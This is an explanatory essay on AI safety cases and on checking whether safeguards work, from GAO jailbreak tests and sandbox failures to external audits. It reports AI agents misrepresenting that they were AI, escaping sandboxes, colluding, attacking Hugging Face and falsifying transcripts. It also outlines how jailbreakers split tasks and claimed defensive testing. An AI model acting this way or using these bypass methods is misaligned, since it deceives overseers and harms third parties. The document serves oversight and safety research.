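Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right if the company publishes a range of results. A critic who thinks there are ten attempts a year, rather than four, can then change that input and see whether the conclusion changes. A single figure, such as $20 million, would not show how much of the answer came from guesswork.

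### Can a safety case become mere paperwork?

Safety cases have failed badly in other fields. On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the loss, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and later summarised its findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

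The aircraft's manufacturers had spent four years writing its safety case, for which they were paid several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write it, and few there knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the one that proved fatal, but it still "said the kit was 'safe'", as Haddon-Cave put it.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general had produced a culture of "paper safety". Their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Auditors checked the process more than the substance, and the finished documents went unused.

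AI developers could easily make the same mistakes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how a company that wants to show its system is safe might unconsciously choose tests less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The external reviewers found that the main claim was too vague and that tests on specific tasks gave only weak evidence that the model lacked the dangerous abilities.

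The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They think many AI safety cases invite the criticism by starting with a finished model and arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers trust an aircraft engine mainly because of how they designed it, and testing is only one part of the case for its safety.

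Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming the equipment is safe. Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. A new name would probably have changed little unless someone also had to look for reasons the system was dangerous.

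He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator, rather than industry, to write the documents. An AI developer is in the manufacturer's position, so a safety case it writes alone repeats part of the Nimrod arrangement, even though its staff know the system well.

Another reply is that one notorious failure doesn't discredit safety cases, which many industries use. Wilkinson makes this point in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* against the engineer Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic, and says data from the North Sea do not support her doubts about offshore safety cases. But Buhl and colleagues, who favour using them for AI, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. *Safety Cases*, a paper on this lack of evidence, proposes studying how and under what circumstances they meet their users' needs.

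The misuse safety case is somewhat less likely to be written once and then ignored, because each new red-team result changes the risk estimate. If a universal jailbreak cuts evasion time to almost nothing, the estimate rises and the one-month rule applies. But if the company also chooses the figures for the number of attempts and the damage per success, it could lower them until the estimate falls back below the threshold. It should set both figures before the red team starts, and publish its reasons if it changes them later.

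## Why can a safeguard be built and still not work?

A safety case can also be wrong because the safeguard doesn't do what the argument assumes. This can happen in several ways, each of which needs a different repair. A safeguard may stop a user's first request but not repeated attempts, or block one route to a harm but leave another open. It may lose its effect over time, or never have run as its designers described. Several safeguards may fail at once because they share a weakness.

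### Refusals that give way

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Every chatbot refused at first, but the investigators obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO published its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), on November 18.

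After consulting experts and visiting sites, the GAO judged the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. One named a date with no scheduled event, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI objected that the GAO didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from the rest.

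FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes the GAO's conclusion that malicious actors with these plans "could have caused grave harm". That conclusion goes beyond what the GAO tested. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed, and it did not test some of the instructions for safety reasons.

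The GAO also did not test whether the plans added anything to what attackers can already do. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. An uplift trial could make that comparison if experts judged the plans without knowing which team had used a chatbot and which had used only a search engine.

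The GAO ran four tests, one per chatbot, and agreed that this was too few for statistical significance or for ranking the companies. All four tests got past the safeguards. If we treat them as a sample of similar tests, the true rate of getting past could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence, which would still be a poor result for a safeguard against bombings.

The companies' other safeguards added little. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. A suspension that late may help the police, but it doesn't stop the user from getting the plan. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

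OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. This is some evidence of improvement, but the replay reused the original requests, and an investigator would have changed them after meeting the refusals.

### Another way to the same help

A safeguard may block one route while people take another. Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. Running these tools used to take expertise, but AI agents can now operate them for people who lack it. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, investigated whether developers could build barriers into the tools to keep agents out. The barriers were ineffective, largely because several leading models concealed or misrepresented the fact that they were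 AI systems.

This kind of barrier depends on information from the party it is supposed to exclude, like a website that asks visitors to type in their age. Stricter wording wouldn't fix it. The developer needs evidence that an agent can't easily invent, such as a check on the account's owner.

Some tool developers go further and keep a tool's code and weights private so that only approved users can run it, which is one form of managed access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends tiers of access based on each tool's risk, and argues that controlling access also makes other safeguards harder to remove. However, managed access keeps a capability from outsiders only if they can't build their own version.

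*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could build a tool that performs one function of an existing biological tool. The researchers, from UK AISI and the nonprofit SecureBio, gave four agents either the scientific paper about the original tool or only its abstract. The agents also had the training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. Each tool's score is a percentage of the original tool's score on the same measure.

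| Tool | Public code and weights? | Average score with the full paper, lowest to highest agent | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A molecular design tool, which the researchers don't name | No | 99% to 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Yes | 77% to 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | Yes | No clear reproduction | $31 |

The unnamed tool is the only one of the three that its developer kept private, and all four agents matched it. But the score was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, which doesn't show whether they would have any biological effect. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known structures from a stored list, so it hadn't built the tool. The original developers' training code scored zero within the same 12 hours, so agents might do better with more time.

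The agents may also have remembered some of the published tools from their training. An AI judge found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but only 3 of 24 at the private tool.

Hiding the details made little difference. When the agents saw only the abstract, their average score for ProteinMPNN fell from 92% to 85%, and their average for the private tool didn't fall. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself ensure control over a tool's capabilities, and call for more work on controlling data. Their experiment didn't test such controls, because every agent received the data.

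A developer who tests each product separately could miss both problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and biological tools together may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators examine either one alone.

### Protection that wears off

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black point out in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could also help people modify existing tools to get round the tools' safeguards. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers often rely on removing dangerous material from the training data.

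*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, found that filtering dangerous material out of training text was a promising approach. Models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous material, whereas earlier methods had struggled to survive more than a few dozen. However, a later study puts the computing cost of such an attack at less than $100.

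That study is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), whose team included researchers from UK AISI. They trained models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. At each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

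The filtering worked, and it was selective. In one task, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers correlated the predictions with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

The average hides large differences between viral families. On this task, one family accounted for most of the loss in the largest model, and two others showed almost none. A developer who reported only the average would overstate the protection for those two.

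The protection was also cheap to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, the models regained almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single specialised chip and cost $47 to $79. This excludes finding suitable sequences, although for proteins most of them are public. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes separate research in which harmful knowledge persisted inside filtered biological models and common techniques could recover it.

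Restoring a model with 3 billion weights cost three to six times as much as restoring one with 650 million, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The trend is uncertain because they trained each model only once and used a single design. They also measured how well the models predict, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm.

For open-weight models, a useful commitment would state how much money and time an attacker would need, as of a stated date, to restore the capability that the safeguard removed. Both amounts will probably fall as computing gets cheaper and attackers improve their methods. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to decide before release whether the protection will last long enough.

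### Test environments that weren't isolated

Developers often test dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain whatever a model does. In July 2026, sandboxes failed at OpenAI and UK AISI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the OpenAI case. On July 8, the company launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, which wasn't designed to keep users apart. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

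OpenAI had also given the agents no direct access to the internet. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in that same repository. One piece of software was therefore keeping the agents separate both from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards, so their own restraints were also weaker than usual.

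There were warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and blamed a failure of alignment as much as of security. A better sandbox would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

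METR had good access to what the agents wrote, but its investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though these agents were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anyone who uses such transcripts to monitor agents needs a second record that the agents can't alter.

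UK AISI's incident came later that month, in tests on two simulated corporate networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The agents could reach the real internet, and one tried to get a real software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. UK AISI had switched off the models' filters to measure their full abilities, so only the test environment and the monitoring were left to contain them. The monitoring worked, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

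The incident happened despite UK AISI's expertise. According to its list of publications, UK AISI had released a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March. On July 7, less than three weeks before the incident, it had also described a search for configuration mistakes on its research platform.

A network diagram can't establish that an environment is isolated, so before each run, testers can use a harmless program inside it to try to contact an outside address and a neighbouring sandbox. If either attempt succeeds, the run shouldn't start. This test won't reveal an unknown flaw in shared software, so testers also need to list every service the sandboxes share and attack those services directly.

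Even good alarms don't help if people stop responding to them. In tests of American weapons systems, warnings were so common that operators no longer noticed them, according to a GAO report covered in *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (The Intercept, 2018). One weapons programme took months to apply security patches that were due within three weeks.

### Testing every announced feature

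Outsiders can check many safeguards without seeing any code. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with researchers from New York University and Northeastern University and several child-safety groups. They used test accounts to try 47 safety features that Meta had announced for younger Instagram users.

| Rating | Features | Share |
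|---|---|---|
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |
| Reduced harm, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |

Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. Both sides could be partly right, since a few features might produce those benefits while most of the others did nothing. Reuters, which saw internal documents, reported that Meta's safety staff had warned the company wasn't maintaining its automated detection of content about self-harm and eating disorders.

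An AI auditor could copy the method by listing every safeguard in a company's system card, safety framework and announcements, writing a simple test for each, and running it on every product the safeguard is supposed to cover. The result would be a count that anyone can understand and that the company could dispute safeguard by safeguard.

The auditor should improve on the method in three ways. The first is to count "ineffective" and "no longer available" safeguards separately, because an ineffective safeguard needs a better design, while an unavailable one needs to be switched back on. The second is to include safeguards that outsiders can't test. A tester with an ordinary account can see whether a chatbot refuses a request, but not whether a monitor flagged the conversation or anyone read the alert, so the company would have to give the auditor access to its logs. The third is to publish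 the full list along with the total, because the total gives a minor notification setting the same weight as a block on messages from strangers.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose a company uses three filters that each stop 90% of harmful requests. If the filters fail independently, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the same requests defeat every filter, 10% get through, and the second and third filters add nothing.

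Even a small overlap in the filters' failures can make this calculation far too optimistic. If 1% of requests defeat all three filters because of a common weakness, and the filters' other failures are independent, about 107 of the 10,000 requests get through instead of 10, even though each filter still stops 90%. A fourth filter with the same weakness would reduce the 107 only to about 101.

Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single cause disables several components at once. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami disabled almost all of the plant's backup generators, largely because so much of the equipment was low enough to flood. The number of generators would have been a misleading measure of the plant's safety.

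To measure how much the filters' failures overlap, testers should run every filter on every request. Otherwise the earlier filters block most of the requests, and testers can't tell how the later ones would have handled them. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the second should miss about 10 of the 100 that the first missed. If it misses 60, the two filters together let through 6% of the harmful requests instead of 1%.

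This takes far fewer requests than measuring the final figure directly. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% get past all three filters, testers would need about 3,000 requests with no failures. But smaller samples leave considerable uncertainty. If the second filter misses 10 of the 100, its true miss rate on such requests could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

Testers should repeat the comparison for each language, format and product, because filters that fail independently on English text may all fail on the same rare language. They should then have a red team attack the whole system to look for shared weaknesses that the fixed requests didn't reveal.

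Layers can also share equipment, as OpenAI's two kinds of isolation did. Testers can list the models, training data, logs and services that safeguards share, then switch off each service in a test copy of the system. If one server crash disables two filters, the filters need separate servers or a rule that blocks requests until the server recovers.

Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. RAND recommends combining restricted access, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Wording that gets past a chatbot's filters won't help anyone buy a controlled chemical. But a scientist with genuine credentials might pass both the chatbot's identity check and the supplier's, so these layers can still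 share a weakness.

### Finding the cause of a failure

In 2006 the GAO warned that poor testing left federal agencies unsure whether their computer security controls were "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can fail to meet these conditions because it was installed incorrectly, doesn't run as intended, or was badly designed, and an AI safeguard can also fail because it isn't maintained.

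When a harmful request or action gets through, investigators can work through four questions in order:

| Question | Where to look | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did it reach the safeguard? | Logs for the product and interface involved | If not, installation |
| Did the safeguard act as designed? | The same input, replayed in a test copy with the intended settings | If the copy stops it, operation |
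| Had the developer made every update that was due? | Dates of weakness reports, planned updates and patches | If not, and the update would have stopped it, upkeep |
| Did it get through a safeguard that was in place, running and current? | The original requirement and threat model | If so, design |

Investigators should replay a request several times, because a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. If the safeguard is a human reviewer, investigators can compare what the reviewer did with the written procedure.

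The chatbots' refusals in the GAO's test look like a design failure, since every chatbot refused at first and then gave in when the testers persisted. The account suspension that came after the testing is harder to classify, and doing so would require the company's own records. The delay was part of the design if the company's monitors review conversations only once a week, but a failure of operation if they should have acted the same day.

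If a company misdiagnoses why a safeguard failed, its repair won't work. For example, if it blames its reviewers for a design failure, it may retrain them all, and the same requests will still get through. Investigators should also keep looking after they find the first failure. If one interface lacked a filter, they should test the request against that filter before anyone adds it there, because the filter might not have blocked the request.

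## How is effectiveness checked after release, and by whom?

Investigators can trace only the failures that somebody noticed. Years without a disaster prove little about whether a company's safeguards prevent rare harms, though the company may take that record as a sign that they work.

A few years without a rare harm are weak evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose the harm would occur once in 20 years, on average, without a safeguard. Even if the safeguard does nothing, the chance of five years without the harm is e^(−5/20), or about 78%. Someone who initially thought a useless safeguard and a perfect one equally likely should be only 56% confident in the perfect one after those five years. With a useless safeguard, the chance of seeing no harm falls to 5% only after about 60 years, and AI developers replace their models within months.

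A disaster is much stronger evidence about whether the safeguard works than a period without one. The safeguard in this example is meant to make the harm ten times rarer, so the chance of at least one disaster in five years is about 2.5% if it works and 22% if it does nothing. A disaster should reduce an undecided person's confidence that the safeguard works from 50% to about 10%. Evaluators want to find out before a disaster happens, so they look for more frequent events.

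### What to count

Repeated red-teaming allows the most controlled comparison, because the testers decide who attacks and for how long. It can also reveal problems that earlier testing missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use them. It later combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

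A developer should repeat old attacks to check that its patches still work, and add new ones to learn how vulnerable its system is now. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so tests run in January could not have included it.

Bounties attract attackers whom a developer would never have thought to hire, but the number of successes depends on the reward and on who takes part. Anthropic published results for two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. In a private programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The company then opened a more usable version to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it,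 and four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Both the classifiers and the participants had changed, so the results can't show which change made the difference.

People who find a jailbreak outside a bounty programme also need somewhere to report it. In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (the British government's cybersecurity authority) explored how far the software industry's disclosure practices suit AI safeguards. They recommend a clearly defined scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, and advise developers to deal with basic weaknesses before inviting the public to take part.

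A software bug usually affects one product, and a patch removes it, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, succeed only some of the time, and survive a patch if someone rewords it. A company that receives a report of a jailbreak therefore needs a way to warn its rivals. The report may also contain dangerous instructions, so the finder needs a secure way to send it.

Disclosure programmes also provide the dates a company needs to calculate its time to patch, which the one-month correction rule in the example safety case depends on. The company should publish its longest delay and the number of weaknesses still open as well as the average, because an average can mislead. If a company fixes nine weaknesses in a day each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, the average is about 21 days, but an attacker needs only the tenth. The company should count a weakness as patched only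 when a tester has tried and failed to make the attack work again with small changes, which may be well after an engineer marks the problem as fixed.

Near misses are failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of test runs, the severity of each incident and a definition of losing control.

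Counts of near misses also rise when detection improves. Suppose a company records 30 near misses one year and 45 the next. Testers plant fake incidents in both years, and the monitors catch 50% of them in the first year and 90% in the second. Dividing the recorded counts by these rates gives true numbers of about 60 and 50, so near misses fell even though the recorded count rose by half. This correction works only if the planted incidents resemble real ones. UK AISI warned in a November 2026 case study that the choice of attacks can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

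Outside reports can help estimate how many incidents the monitors miss. If monitors find 40 incidents, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the monitors caught half of the incidents outsiders reported. The total is then about 80 if outsiders are equally likely to notice an incident whether or not the monitors caught it, and higher if both tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents.

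The number of account bans is hard to interpret on its own, because a rise could mean more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but many people who lose an account never appeal. If a company banned 10,000 accounts and reversed 60 of the bans on appeal, the appeals alone would suggest an error rate of 0.6%. If a second team then re-examined 500 randomly chosen bans and found 25 wrong, the estimated rate would be about 5%, or about 500 wrongful bans. The company should also estimate how many banned users return under another name.

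Confirmed misuse is the most direct evidence that a safeguard has failed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. The attackers got past the model's refusals by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic's monitoring later detected the campaign, and the company banned the accounts. Published cases like this show how people get past safeguards, but they give only a minimum for the amount of misuse.

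### Users in crisis and minors

Some harms to users are common enough to measure. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI updated its GPT-5 model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant responses in recent real conversations had fallen by 65%.

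This is good evidence that the model's responses changed in the intended direction, but it does not yet show that harm fell. OpenAI wrote the definition of a compliant response, and the clinicians who rated its models' answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A response can also meet that definition without helping the user. Someone who receives a hotline number may call it, ignore it, or move to a companion app with weaker safeguards. The remaining failures could also involve the people at greatest risk.

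The number of bad responses can also change little even when the share of good ones rises. If the failure rate in use fell from 23% to 9% while the number of people in crisis who used the chatbot doubled, there would still be 18 failures for every 23 before.

Researchers could measure the effect on users directly by randomly assigning consenting users to one of two responses that clinicians consider acceptable, then asking about self-harm three months later. If 5% of people harmed themselves after one response and 4% after the other, a trial would need about 6,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, the two groups would equal just over 1% of the people in OpenAI's estimate for a single week. Many would drop out, and researchers would need a plan for anyone in immediate danger. But psychiatrists have run comparable trials. In 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan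 Bostrom reported that people who had declined further treatment after a suicidal crisis were less likely to die by suicide over the next two years if they received occasional caring letters.

California's rules on companion chatbots are less ambitious. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to report annually, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The number of referrals doesn't show how well the safeguard works, because a rise could mean that more users were in crisis, that the system got better at detecting them, or that it gave the hotline number to people who didn't need it.

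Safeguards for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. In January 2026, OpenAI began using behaviour on ChatGPT to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and such a system recognises 90 of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Ten minors would then get the adult version, and 45 of the 135 accounts given teenage protections would belong to adults. Fresh test accounts, which worked well for checking Instagram's features, would be less useful here because they have no history of behaviour to judge. A panel of families who agree to share their real ages would be a better test.

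Surveys can also measure harm to minors directly. Arturo Béjar, who later led the tests of Instagram's features, worked on a 2021 survey at Meta in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. A company that repeated such a survey before and after introducing a safeguard, with a comparison group, would learn far more about the safeguard's effect than by counting blocked messages.

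### Who does the checking

A company's own staff can see the most. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Internal auditors can check whether logging, access controls and incident response work in the live product. Findings on these systems also stay valid longer than jailbreak test results. The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assessment and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

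Internal auditors usually work for the company, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that genuine independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving, founder-led company. If only the board sees the findings, the public can conclude that an audit took place but can't learn the results.

Companies also pay outsiders, for example to certify their security. A certificate can show that particular controls exist and ran for a stated period, but not that they would stop a determined attacker. Payment creates a conflict of interest, since an assessor may want more work. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that Anthropic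 and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year and could survive losing the deal, but the team that negotiated it might not want to upset Anthropic.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company without joining its staff. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

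The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the review ended. The evaluators couldn't disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Outsiders can therefore conclude that the monitoring had serious gaps in July, but they can't tell whether it works now.

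In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much broader access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes as roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the six can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

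Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If no critical review appears, the public can't tell whether SecureBio found no problems or Anthropic withheld permission.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced narrower agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error.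 Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's. They compare with METR's terms at Anthropic as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
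|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
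| What the evaluator can say about removals | That it disagrees, without revealing the content | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. That could discourage the people with the most worrying information from speaking. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

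Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Readers would still have good reason to believe any flaw Transluce reports despite these limits. The objection is strongest if Transluce finds no flaws, because readers would then need to know which models and records it couldn't examine. Transluce will help by publishing which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. But it can't publish results on internal-only models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. Only the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

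OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some delay is reasonable while engineers fix a dangerous flaw. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, so a report delayed by three months might describe a model that few people still use.

A favourable report is more useful if it states whether any redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that none was, except where noted. Readers who trust METR can then rely on its conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

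Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, and they can draw on secret intelligence about attackers. But UK AISI tests models before release by agreement with companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a September Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out on September 22. A senior US official defended the request as standing policy for American companies' frontier models. Neither company had confirmed the story when Kelly wrote.

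UK AISI still had access to some models. On September 28, it published tests of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which it found more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations. But when the institute publishes nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether the model passed or whether the institute had access to it at all. The public could infer more from the lack of a report if the institute had a legal right of access. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

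### Tests that the law forbids

Even an evaluator with full access can't directly test some safeguards. Intentionally generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even to check that a model refuses. There are also no standard test sets, because accessing the images is illegal. According to *Position*, developers have the models and the expertise but generally can't hold or generate the material, reporting hotlines can hold it but can't test whether models generate it, and law enforcement agencies can do both but may lack the money or technical skill.

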